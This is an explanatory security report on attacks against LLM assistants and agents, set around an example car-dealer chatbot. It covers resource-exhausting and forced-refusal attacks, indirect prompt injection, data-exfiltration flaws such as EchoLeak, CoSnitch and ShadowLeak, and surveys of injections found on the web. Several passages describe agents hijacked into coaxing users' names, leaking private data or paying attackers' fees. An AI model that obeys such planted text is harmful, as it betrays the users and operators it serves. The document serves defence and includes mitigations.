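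They tested six models on two sets of tool-use tasks. The attack increased Mistral Large's output the most, from 87 tokens per task to 57,255, or 658 times. Llama-3.3-70B's output rose from 260 tokens per task to 81,830, which at $20 per million tokens raises the cost of a task from half a cent to $1.64. The smallest increase among the six models was about 66 times. Llama-3.3-70B still succeeded on 96.2% of tasks under attack, compared with 98.1% without it. None of the six public benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues audited would measure the extra cost.

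The experiment used a simulated agent, and the attacker controlled the tool from the start. That is a big advantage, because in a real attack the dealer would first have to connect its assistant to a stranger's server.

A tool can sometimes keep an agent working without giving it false information. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that companies provide with subscription software. The customer pays a fixed fee, so the provider pays for any extra work. In the attack, a malicious customer supplies a tool that truthfully reports whether a background job has finished, such as copying changes made to a staff directory, and asks the agent to confirm that the job is complete. If other people keep changing the directory, the job stays unfinished and the agent may keep checking.

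In one task, the agent had to create a channel for a team and post a message. It normally made five tool calls. Under attack, it made 200 in each of three runs and stopped only because it reached the experiment's limit of 200 steps. The 40-fold increase therefore depends partly on the limit Yu and colleagues chose. Their largest increase on any task was about 94-fold, measured in requests to other software.

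To check that the added tool and request were not simply expensive in themselves, Yu and colleagues compared the median number of calls in two conditions:

α = C(directory keeps changing) / C(directory has settled).

The agent, task, tool and request are the same in both cases, so a high α means the unfinished job caused the extra calls. The results come from selected tasks with a simulated status report, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work on a real product.

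### Empty replies and forced refusals

An attack can also make a service unusable without raising its operator's bill. Geiping and colleagues found 16-token texts that made LLaMA-2-7b-chat end its reply immediately, whatever conversation came before. Empty replies are among the cheapest to generate, so a monitor that tracks only spending would miss this attack.

Geiping and colleagues call this kind of attack "control". It counts as denial of service when someone other than the attacker loses the reply. A visitor who types such a text into the dealer's chat window ends only their own conversation, which harms nobody. But if the text is in a review of a popular hatchback, every customer who asks about that car may get a blank reply.

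Forced endings are harder to classify when the application is an agent. If an attacker stops the dealer's assistant after it has cancelled a viewing but before it has booked the new one, the customer ends up with no appointment. If the attacker wanted that result, the attack is misdirection and the forced ending is only the method. Geiping and colleagues also suggest that texts that force an ending might one day be used to shut down an agent that people had lost control of, which would protect others. A forced ending is therefore better treated as a technique than as a goal.

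A refusal can have the same effect as an empty reply. Some texts made LLaMA-2-7b-chat refuse on any topic, and a similar text planted in a review could stop the assistant from discussing even the size of a boot. Feiglin and colleagues mention an earlier study, *Safeguard is a Double-edged Sword*, which showed that attackers can block harmless requests by setting off false alarms in safety filters.

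This creates a problem for some defences against misdirection. If the dealer's code stops the assistant whenever a detector finds suspicious text, a rival can stop the assistant just by posting something suspicious. Leaving out the flagged review and answering from the other records would be safer. The code could also respond to an empty reply by running the request again without any reviews, though this requires a second model call.

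### Evidence from real use

There is little evidence of such attacks on working businesses. The measurements above come from researchers who attacked models or test systems themselves. *Clawdrain* (2026) describes the evidence from deployed systems as limited for resource attacks through third-party *skills*, which are files that tell an agent how to do a particular task. The clearest real attempt among the cases already described is the Brazilian court filing that contained an instruction for the model to refuse every command, and there is no evidence that it stopped the court's assistant from working.

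This doesn't mean the attacks are rare. A company with an unexpectedly large bill may not know whether an attacker, a careless customer or a mistake in its own code caused it, and it has little reason to publish the bill. A planted puzzle would be especially hard to find, because the customers who set it off are genuine and get correct answers.

### Limits and the honest work they cut off

An operator can limit the damage without knowing whether a request is malicious. But a limit that treats everyone alike also affects people with a good reason for a long task:

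| Limit | What it achieves | Honest work it may cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on tokens per model call | Fixes the most that one call can cost | Translating a long manual |
| Budget for a whole task | Fixes the most that an agent can spend on it | Comparing every car in stock |
| Limit on requests per visitor | Slows down a flood | Many quick questions from an office that shares one internet address |
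| Detection of repeated text or tool calls | Ends some loops early | A long table, or waiting for a slow job |
| Turn-taking between requests | Keeps one request from blocking the others | Long calculations, which take longer to finish |

A token cap has to count hidden reasoning, or a planted puzzle can get around it. The model may then use its whole allowance on reasoning, leaving the dealer to pay for an empty reply. A cap on each call is not enough for an agent. When Zhou and colleagues limited each call to 16,384 tokens, the attack used more calls. The code needs to add up tokens and tool calls over the whole task and stop when the total reaches the budget.

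Limits on the number of requests do little against long replies. A visitor who kept to ten requests a minute for a full day could send 14,400. At 12 cents each, as in the long-reply calculation, they would cost the dealer about $1,730. A limit on tokens per visitor would be more effective. Neither limit stops an attack that uses planted text, because the requests come from many ordinary customers.

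A spending limit for the whole website can make it easier for an attacker to shut down the assistant. Suppose the dealer switches the assistant off once it has spent $50 in a day. An attacker would need about 19,500 requests to use that up with ordinary replies at 0.26 cents each, but only about 415 with replies at 12 cents. The dealer's loss is limited, but the assistant stays off until the next morning. Separate budgets for each customer help if customers have to log in, but an anonymous visitor can just start a new session.

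Li and colleagues tested two of the other measures on their stronger server. The first checked for repeated sequences of four tokens and ended replies that repeated them too often. The server still broke down after only several tens of attack requests, and the checks slowed normal replies. The second sent each request to the back of the queue after every 1,024 tokens. This kept the service running against one attacker, but long legitimate tasks took much longer, and several attackers at once could still fill the queue. Turn-taking alone also doesn't reduce the bill, since a long reply costs the same whether the model writes it all at once or in pieces.

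The dealer could use ordinary code for repeated status checks. The code can check every minute whether a job has finished and call the model again only when the status changes or a deadline passes. A legitimate job can then take an hour without the model having to process the conversation again at every check.

Asking the model to be brief is a simple defence, but the results vary. Feiglin and colleagues added a short reminder to the prompts, which shortened replies for most types of attack but worked poorly on requests for token-heavy text. On ordinary questions, the reminder made GPT-5's replies about 30% shorter with no loss of quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies shrank from 647 tokens to 51, and its share of complete answers fell from 93.2% to 54.8%. Most of the rest were partial answers, so an operator who used this reminder would save money but often give customers less than they asked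 for.

Kumar and colleagues tried to remove planted puzzles by having a model rewrite the retrieved text. The amount of reasoning was then between half and one and a half times normal, depending on the version of the attack. Accuracy was 40% or 50%, compared with 60% without an attack or a defence. The same table gives an accuracy of 100% for the attack with no defence. It's hard to see why a planted puzzle would improve the answers that much, so the test was probably small.

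They also suggest setting the amount of reasoning from the user's question before the model reads any outside text. A question about fuel economy could get 500 reasoning tokens, whatever the reviews contain. This is similar to choosing an agent's tools in advance and has a similar weakness. A short question, such as whether one car will be cheaper to own than another over five years, can need a lot of reasoning, and the application would have to guess how much from the question alone.

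## What access each kind of attack needs

The access an attacker needs depends on their goal, how they find the text, how it reaches the model and whether anything has to come back to them. Even two denial-of-service attacks can need different access. A rival only needs to be able to post a review to plant a time-wasting puzzle on the dealer's website, but Geiping and colleagues needed a model's weights to find the text that made it give very long replies.

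### Five forms of access

Someone who types into the application writes one part of the prompt and reads the reply. Verma and colleagues point out that consumer applications typically don't let users call the model directly.

An attacker who can *place text where the application will read it* can influence another user's session, where the assistant may have that user's access to records. The attacker usually can't see the reply.

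*An account with special rights* can be a login to the application or a developer's account with the model's provider. A salesperson's login may give access to customer files that a visitor can't reach. A developer's account lets its holder write a system prompt and send thousands of requests from a program, but those requests go to the model alone, without the dealer's records or tools.

*Token probabilities*, which some providers have returned along with the text, show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. An attacker who sees only a refusal learns much less. Probabilities can also reveal a hidden prompt, and Verma and colleagues report that larger models are no harder to attack in this way. Withholding the probabilities may not be enough, because researchers have recovered them using a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely.

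An attacker who has *the model's weights* can calculate which changes to a text would help an attack succeed, as GCG does. They can run as many trials as their own computers allow, and the operator sees none of them.

### Why these forms are not a ladder

Verma and colleagues order attacks by the access they need, starting with the application's input, then the provider's interface and stand-in models, then retrieved records and tools, and finally the weights and the training process. This order gives an operator a rough idea of who might attempt each attack. Anybody can type into a public chatbot, but Verma and colleagues expect attacks on weights and training data to come mainly from insiders or states.

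But a higher position in the order doesn't include the lower ones. Retrieved records rank above the provider's interface, yet an attacker can add to them by posting a review, which takes no programming and no account with the provider. Someone who has downloaded the weights of the dealer's model is near the top but can't open the customer files. One attacker has more access than another only if they can do everything the other can and more. By that test, we can't rank the reviewer, the salesperson and the holder of the weights.

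Planted text can also succeed more often than typed text. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. Typed attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and planted ones in 27.1%. For forbidden actions alone, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. However, competitors could watch what the agent did with their planted text, and an outsider often can't.

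An attacker can sometimes get the same feedback by combining two forms of access. A rival who has posted a review of a hatchback can open the chat, ask about the car and see how the assistant responds. Someone who emails the sales staff can't test the attack this way.

### An attacker who never opens the application

An attacker can inject prompts into an application without using it, if the application reads text the attacker controls. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Not what you've signed up for* and called it indirect prompt injection. Early research on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the user. The paper listed several ways to deliver the text. A search engine could retrieve it from a web page, a coding assistant could load it with somebody else's software, or the attacker could email it or trick a user into pasting it. A short planted text could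 also make the assistant fetch a longer one.

Greshake and colleagues tried this on three kinds of system. The first was a mock chat application they had built on OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. It could search, open web addresses, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes, but its tools returned prepared content and never accessed a real website or inbox. The second was Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4 and could read the page a user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser. For this test, they kept the pages containing their instructions on their own computers so that no other user would come across them. The third was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers.

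The main demonstrations cover three of the four categories:

| Category | System | What the planted text achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Bing Chat and the mock application | The assistant coaxed the user into giving a real name, which a link or search could pass to the attacker |
| Misdirection of a person | Bing Chat | It announced a false gift card, gave wrong summaries, and denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize |
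| Misdirection of a program | Mock application | It emailed the planted text to people in the user's address book, whose own assistants might then read it |
| Misdirection of a program | Mock application | It fetched new orders from a mock attacker's server, or saved the planted text in its notes and followed it again in a later session |
| Denial of service | Bing Chat | It worked on a slow background task until it timed out, or returned links with no text |

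In one test of the name attack, a researcher posed as a journalist and asked Bing Chat about the weather. The planted instructions were to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but they suggested no topic or technique. Bing Chat asked about his plans, then his work, then whether he wrote under his real name. Once it had a name, it offered him a link to an exclusive online community and a code it claimed to have made for him. Greshake and colleagues were thinking of a state that wants to identify journalists or whistleblowers.

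These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would work. Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates, although they report that their texts often worked on the first attempt. The attack on Copilot was weaker. It depended heavily on the surrounding code and lost much of its effect in larger programs.

Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but followed such text when it came from a web page. Microsoft seems to have filtered only the chat window. The products have changed a lot since then, but an attack through outside content still worked in the 2026 test of Bunq's banking assistant, where a stranger only needed to send the customer two cents.

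### Finding an attack and delivering it

Verma and colleagues distinguish between planning an attack and executing it, which can require different access. Geiping and colleagues used model weights only for planning, when they tried between 256,000 and about 1.5 million candidate texts for each attack. Executing the attack takes a single message, and anyone can paste the finished text into a chat window or a review.

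Verma and colleagues classify an attack by the higher of the two levels of access. This can make an attack look rarer than it is, because one person with the model's weights can publish a text that thousands of people without the weights can use.

An attacker who searches on the live assistant has to send it many odd requests, which the dealer could notice, and a limit on requests would slow the search down. Attackers can avoid both problems by searching on their own computer and sending nothing until the text is ready, but they can download the dealer's exact model only if its weights are public. If the model is closed, meaning its developer keeps the weights secret, the attacker has to search on a different model and hope that the text *transfers*, or works on the dealer's model too.

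### How often attacks transfer to closed models

Most recent figures come from research on jailbreaks, which also have to overcome safety training. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), an attack text found in 500 search steps on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models.

Newer closed models resist attacks better. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that every earlier attack it tested scored 0% on GPT-5, while its own method reached 18.67%. In many tests the model began to comply but a separate filter blocked the reply, so some of the resistance came from outside the model. *JailBound* (2026) built its attacks on an open Qwen model and found that they transferred least to systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, with an intermediate rate for Gemini models.

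*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) tests an attack closer to misdirection, using text that moves an item up a list ranked by a model. The researchers computed the text on Llama-3.1-8B, where it brought items to an average rank of 3.37. On three other open models, the average was within about half a place of that. On GPT-5.1 it worsened to 5.76, and they consider reliable attacks on closed models an open problem.

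People who write attacks by hand get similar results. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and reran them on 15 models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on less robust models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model.

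*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry. Injections that hijacked an agent running on GPT-5 also hijacked other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1, an open and less robust model.

Simple arithmetic accounts for some of this difference, which can arise even if both models have the same kinds of weakness. Suppose 40 attacks beat a weak model, and ten of those are the only ones that also beat a strong model. All the attacks that beat the strong model then transfer to the weak one, but only 25% of the attacks that beat the weak model transfer to the strong one.

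The robustness of the source model therefore seems to matter more than whether its weights are public. This may explain why *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that attacks found on gpt-oss-120B, a large open model, transfer to closed frontier models at high rates. The weights of a small open model are useful against an operator who runs a similar or old model, but they are a poor substitute for access to the most robust closed models.

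The effort a search takes depends on where the attacker does it. Five hundred steps on one small model take fairly little compute, but a search over several open models at once takes far more. Attackers who worked directly on the target in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues averaged about 12 attempts per success on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 200 on Claude Opus 4.5. Some successful texts failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model.

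Attackers can avoid most of that work by reusing other people's attacks. A selection of attacks from the 2025 competition made most of the 19 models tested break their rules in nearly every scenario, using 10 to 100 queries per scenario. The tests included two models that had not been in the competition. The models were from early 2025, so newer ones may take more queries.

### Whether anything has to come back

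A *return path* is how the application's output reaches the attacker. Extraction always needs one, because the attacker has to receive the secret. An attacker who types the request gets the output in the chat window. An attacker who plants text needs the application to send the secret out some other way. Greshake and colleagues describe several, including an email, a request to a web address the attacker controls, and a link that carries the data when the user clicks it. Most of these use a tool, which may be another reason Iyer and colleagues placed 45 of their 49 types of indirect injection under hijacking and none under exfiltration.

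Misdirection doesn't need a return path to the attacker, but a person or program has to act on the assistant's output. A rival who wants to move a viewing never has to see the assistant's reply. If the dealer stops the assistant from sending email or opening outside addresses, and removes outside links from its replies, an attacker will find it much harder to steal the price note with planted text. The same text could still change the appointment.

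A denial-of-service attack doesn't need the output to reach the attacker or anyone to act on it. If the attack uses planted text, a customer has to ask a question that brings the text into the prompt, but she doesn't have to believe or do anything afterwards. A basic attack only needs the output to appear. An attacker who wants a screenshot has to see the reply themselves or hope that another customer posts it.

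An attacker may still want feedback when the attack doesn't depend on it. Someone who plants text and never sees a reply can't tell whether the attack failed or no customer has triggered it, and so has no good way to improve the text.

### What access outsiders have in practice

Researchers often assume the attacker has whatever access makes an experiment possible. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared such assumptions with survey answers from 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They ran the survey between April and July 2023 and asked who could access each system's training data, inputs, outputs and weights.

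The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders submit inputs and see outputs. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, and 7.4% accepted their inputs without showing them the outputs, as with someone who emails the dealer. The access needed for a white-box attack on a running model was reported by 4.1% of participants, and the access needed for a black-box attack by 34.6%.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, partly because of the number of queries it assumes. Of 11 papers on black-box attacks that make a model misjudge its input, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of their participants reported a limit in that range. Most of the others allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

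This comparison exaggerates the mismatch, because a system with no limit also allows 500 queries. Counting everyone who allowed at least 100 queries, the share is nearly 29%. The finding about weights is more convincing, since neither unlimited queries nor a staff login reveals the weights.

The survey provides little evidence about chatbots like the dealer's, because Grosse and colleagues did not give the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and many of the systems they asked about were probably ordinary predictive models. The answers also cover only the access that practitioners knew about. Someone may truthfully report that outsiders can't query a model but overlook that it reads email from outsiders, so Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be higher.

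Some research on language models still assumes that attackers know more than they would in practice. In the 2026 competition, for example, entrants knew details that a real attacker would have to guess. This assumption matters most for planted attacks on tools. An attacker needs no inside knowledge to ask for the system prompt or request a thousand quiz questions.

The table lists the minimum access each kind of attack usually needs, and what else helps. Extraction and misdirection have two rows each because their requirements depend on the route or the target.

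| Category | Entry | Knowledge of the model | Return path | Victim's participation | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Chat window, or planted text | None for handwritten text; weights help to force an exact reply | None, if the output appears where the attacker wants it | None in the chat window; an ordinary question for planted text | A few on a weak model, hundreds on a well-trained one |
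| Extraction by typing | Chat window; a special account for restricted records | None; token probabilities help | The reply | None | Sometimes one, plus repeats to check that the text is real |
| Extraction through planted text | A review, email, page or file | None; knowing the tools helps | An email, web request or link | An ordinary request, and sometimes a click | Hard to judge without feedback |
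| Misdirection of a person | Planted text, or text the victim pastes | None; weights help to force an exact link | None | Has to believe the output and act on it | One text may reach many readers |
| Misdirection of a program | Usually planted text | None; knowing the tools helps a lot | None | An ordinary request, plus consent if the application asks for it | About 12 to 200 per success on the models at either end of the competition by Dziemian and colleagues |
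| Denial of service | Chat window, planted text or a tool the attacker runs | None for plain requests; weights or a black-box search help to find short texts | None | None in the chat window; an ordinary question for planted text | Many requests for a large bill; one planted text can affect many customers |

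## What each kind of attack does, alone and in combination

A rival who can post a review on the dealer's website might use the review to cost the dealer a few dollars, or to send a customer's home address to a stranger. Both attacks start from the same access, so an attacker's access is a poor guide to the harm they can do. The harm depends on who loses what, whether they can get it back, and how long the attack runs before anyone notices.

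### Who loses, and for how long

The operator is nearly always the one harmed by a basic attack. When the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1, its supplier could shut the chatbot down, but nobody could retract the screenshots. The operator usually finds out quickly, because the attacker wants people to see the result.

An extraction attack can harm the dealer or its customers, depending on which text the attacker gets. The price note is the dealer's secret, but a customer file describes a person who may never have opened the chat. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the dealer may never find out. The dealer can change a leaked password, but there is no easy remedy for a customer whose address has leaked.

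Misdirection mostly hurts the people who rely on the application, such as a buyer who pays a deposit to the wrong person. It can also hurt a third party, such as a litigant whose best argument is missing from a judge's summary. A customer whose viewing was moved can easily move it back if she notices in time, and a bank can sometimes recover a recent payment, but nobody can take back an email that has been sent.

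A denial-of-service attack raises the operator's bill and makes customers wait. Service returns once the operator removes the planted text, but the money already spent is not recovered. Customers will complain within minutes if the assistant stops responding, but a planted puzzle that makes the model do extra work may show up only as a higher monthly bill.

A company can also get such a bill when nobody has attacked its application. An *API key* is the password a company's software uses to call a provider's model. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool, sold on a criminal forum, that runs on stolen keys. The buyer pastes in the keys, sets a spending cap and chooses targets, and the owner of each key pays for attacks on other people's computers. The loss looks like denial of wallet, but limits on the dealer's chat window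 would not prevent it.

How long an attack goes unnoticed can matter as much as its type. Suppose twenty customers a day ask about the hatchback with the planted review. A puzzle that adds 15 cents to each answer costs the dealer $3 a day, or $90 in thirty days. If the review instead sends buyers to a false payment page, and one in fifty pays a £500 deposit, buyers lose £200 a day, or £6,000 in thirty days. These rates are invented, but in both cases a dealer who notices after one day prevents 29/30 of the loss. If the attack leaks customers' addresses, noticing it early protects only the customers who haven't asked yet.

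### The same review with more tools attached

Now suppose the review asks the assistant to look up the customer's file, send its contents to an outside address, and charge £200 to her stored card for an "inspection". The text stays the same while the dealer adds features to the assistant:

| What the assistant has | What the review can achieve | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Stock list and reviews, with text-only replies | A false claim that buyers owe an inspection fee | The dealer's reputation suffers, and a buyer may believe the claim |
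| Also the customer's file | A reply that repeats the customer's own address to her | Usually nobody |
| Also links or images that open outside addresses | Her address and phone number reach the reviewer | The customer |
| Also a tool that charges stored cards | A £200 charge | The customer, or the dealer if it refunds her |

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Mayur Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, makes the same point about agents that read web pages. He considers a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise, but a high-impact target if it can send emails, run commands or make payments.

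The steps in the table add different amounts of harm. Adding the customer's file does almost no harm until the assistant can also send data out, because a leak needs both a source and an exit. An assistant with m kinds of private record and n exits has m × n possible leaks. With three kinds of record, there are six possible leaks if the assistant has two exits, nine if it has three, and none if it has no exits.

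One attack can also make another possible. A caller who has the customer's name, her chosen car and the time of her viewing from a leak can pose as the dealer and ask for a deposit. The customer can lose money days after the leak, and the dealer's logs contain no trace of the call.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented example of such a combination is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant in Microsoft's office software that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Aim Labs, the research group of the company Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim Labs' published account:

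1. The attacker sent an email to an employee of the target company. It contained instructions for the model.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. Following the instructions, the model picked out sensitive details and wrote them into a web address in its reply.
4. The program displaying the reply opened that address automatically, which delivered the details to the attacker's server.

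Security researchers call this a *zero-click* attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack still depended on her using Copilot in a way that made it retrieve the email.

The attack began with indirect injection, and its goal was extraction. The theft also depended on misdirected output, because a program acted on an address that the employee had never asked for. Microsoft officially describes the flaw as "AI command injection", according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, while Aim Labs called it an "LLM scope violation". Reddy and Gujral match the attack's steps to five entries in OWASP's 2023 list.

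A company that puts an attack under a single label can choose the wrong defence. If it files EchoLeak under prompt injection, it will look at the filter on incoming text, but Microsoft had such a filter and it failed. If it files EchoLeak under data leaks, it may check Copilot's permissions and find nothing wrong, because Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. If it looks only at the output, it will see a program loading a web address, which is routine. Interrupting the attack at any of these points would have stopped the theft. Reddy and Gujral recommend protections at several of them, including keeping outside emails apart from internal documents.

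*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, or high. Both records describe the same leak, and in both, the attacker needed no account and no click.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. The flaw did affect a production system, but the only known thefts were the researchers' own tests. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Labs published it, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw found in the same assistant, Copilot, in February 2024. An email could make Copilot search the inbox and put the results into a link. That attack worked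 only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

### More leaks from Copilot, ChatGPT and Grok

The security company Varonis found a flaw in Microsoft Copilot, reported in August 2026, that let an attacker steal users' data. Varonis named it CoSnitch. When a victim clicked a link the attacker had prepared, Copilot ran the attacker's instructions under the victim's account. The attacker could then get what the victim had told Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the attacker could also reach Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar if the victim had connected them. The flaw was the same for everyone, so the loss depended on what each user had connected.

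CoSnitch mainly affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version, as IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft Copilot svela l'input segreto che ha permesso di violarlo* points out, whereas EchoLeak affected a different product. CoSnitch was also harder to undo, because a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, where they would survive a password change and affect later conversations. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 18 August, about eight months after Varonis reported it. Varonis found no sign that attackers had used it.

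The other report concerned Grok, xAI's assistant. If a user asked Grok to summarise a malicious web page, Grok could send the user's chats and other personal information to the attacker. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* reports that Grok was still leaking data in August, although xAI had known about the flaw since June.

The table sets these flaws beside others of the same kind:

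| Flaw | What the victim had to do | Company learned of it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, link in a reply | Use Copilot, then click | February 2024 or later | July 2024 |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Use Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT's Deep Research | Run a research task on a connected inbox | June 2025 | August 2025 |
| CoSnitch, mainly Copilot Personal | Click a prepared link | December 2025 | August 2026 |
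| Grok | Ask for a summary of a web page | June 2026 | Still open when reported in August |

ShadowLeak was especially hard to notice because Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers, so the request carrying the stolen data was sent from there. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that neither the user's browser nor the employer's monitoring would necessarily have recorded the request.

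Similar flaws kept appearing in Microsoft 365 Copilot. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* covers a 2026 flaw that exposed emails and files after one click, which Microsoft also fixed. In December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, by then at Cato Networks, published three more zero-click leaks under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that each started with an email and sent data out by a different route. Microsoft had patched all three by mid-November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. The researchers complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Their evidence supports a slightly narrower conclusion, that blocking one route doesn't help for long if the product keeps gaining new ones.

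### The lethal trifecta

All these leaks involve what Willison (2025), commenting on EchoLeak, calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. A system that combines all three is open to this kind of theft. Willison had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products.

The private data gives the attacker something to steal, the planted text lets them influence the model, and the exit lets them receive the data. If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails, even if the model readily follows strangers' instructions. The dealer can therefore apply the rule without knowing the model's attack success rate. When the assistant summarises a stranger's email, the code can withhold the customer files. When it answers a question about a customer's own file, the code can leave out the reviews. If a task needs both private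 data and text from strangers, the code can block email and outside addresses until the task is over.

Developers can't easily be sure that an application has no exits. The exits in ReLeak were a search engine that fetched images, documents that Copilot had generated, and a code sandbox that Microsoft had intended to isolate from the network. A developer who listed only the email tool and the links in replies would have missed all three.

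The three ingredients don't have to be present at the same time. An assistant might read a hostile page while it has no private data and save the attacker's instructions to its memory. A later session with access to the inbox then supplies the private data. CoSnitch's effect on memory shows that this is realistic, so the dealer would have to apply the rule to all sessions that share a memory.

Willison's rule also covers typed extraction. A visitor who asks for the price note supplies the untrusted text, and the chat window delivers the note to them. Other attacks can work without the full trifecta. A planted puzzle wastes the dealer's money even if the assistant has no customer files and no links. A false recommendation needs only untrusted text and a reader who believes it, so a shopping assistant that reads public pages and displays plain text can still send a buyer to a fraudulent shop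 by name. Charging a stored card needs untrusted text and a payment tool.

This is a warning to operators who treat Willison's rule as a general safety test, more than an objection to Willison, who was writing about stolen data. If the rule were widened to forbid combining untrusted text with anything that costs money, changes a record or influences a reader, almost every useful assistant would break it, so it would no longer help the dealer decide which features to leave out.

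### What planted text on the web asks for

Researchers have found flaws that attackers could exploit. To see what people actually try, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. They removed tutorials and news articles from the matches and added results from two services that scan internet servers, for a total of 15,387 injections. About one in 124,000 pages in the main collection contained an injection.

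They sorted the injections by aim. An injection can have several aims, so the counts add up to more than the total:

| Aim | Injections | Sites | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Mostly denial of service |
| Protecting the site's data from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 | None, or denial of service |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Basic |
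| Overriding instructions with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 | Basic |
| Improving the reputation of a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 | Misdirection of a person |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Extraction |

The match with the four categories is loose. Most of the disruptive texts are requests for rubbish, such as a list of random numbers. Such a request makes the output useless to a company that collects web pages automatically, but it could also be a joke, which would make it a basic attack. The same row includes 157 commands for actions such as deleting files or databases, which are closer to misdirection of a program.

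Many of the people who wrote the injections also differ from the attackers in the earlier examples. Site operators had placed 78% of the injections on their own sites, and a large share of the injections seem to be aimed at programs that copy content without permission. A photographer, for example, might protect her work by using the same technique as an attacker to tell such a program to leave her pages alone.

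The 13 attempts at theft probably understate the interest in stealing data. Khodayari and colleagues searched only for texts that contained known phrases, so they would have missed instructions in unusual wording. Their finding that 99% of the injections try to override the model's task partly reflects the phrases they searched for. They also looked only at public pages, and a thief who wants one company's files has little reason to publish the attack on a website. EchoLeak, for example, arrived by email.

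The injections rarely worked in tests. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. The highest rate at which models followed the planted text was 8%, when smaller models received the page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure, probably because the structure showed that the text came from a comment or another hidden part. Most of the injections were crude and the task was harmless, so these results don't contradict the much higher rates that skilled attackers achieved against agents.

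Google found a similar mix when it searched a store of 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) lists pranks, advice to AI systems, attempts to manipulate search results, and a few attempts at theft or destruction. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google saw few attempts to steal data and hardly any use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Like Khodayari and colleagues, Google had to discard many matches that were educational material. It left social media for a separate study.

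### Payment requests aimed at agents

A few people have tried to make money this way. Forcepoint published ten texts that had been planted on real websites, including a demand for an API key, a command to delete files, and complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Another was an instruction for AI systems to credit a named consultant and recommend his services. Forcepoint selected these examples, so they show the range of aims but not how common each is.

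SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security company Zscaler found a website that offered a software package and told visiting agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. In an isolated test, four of 26 models made the payment, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested, so the records don't show that any agent paid outside the test.

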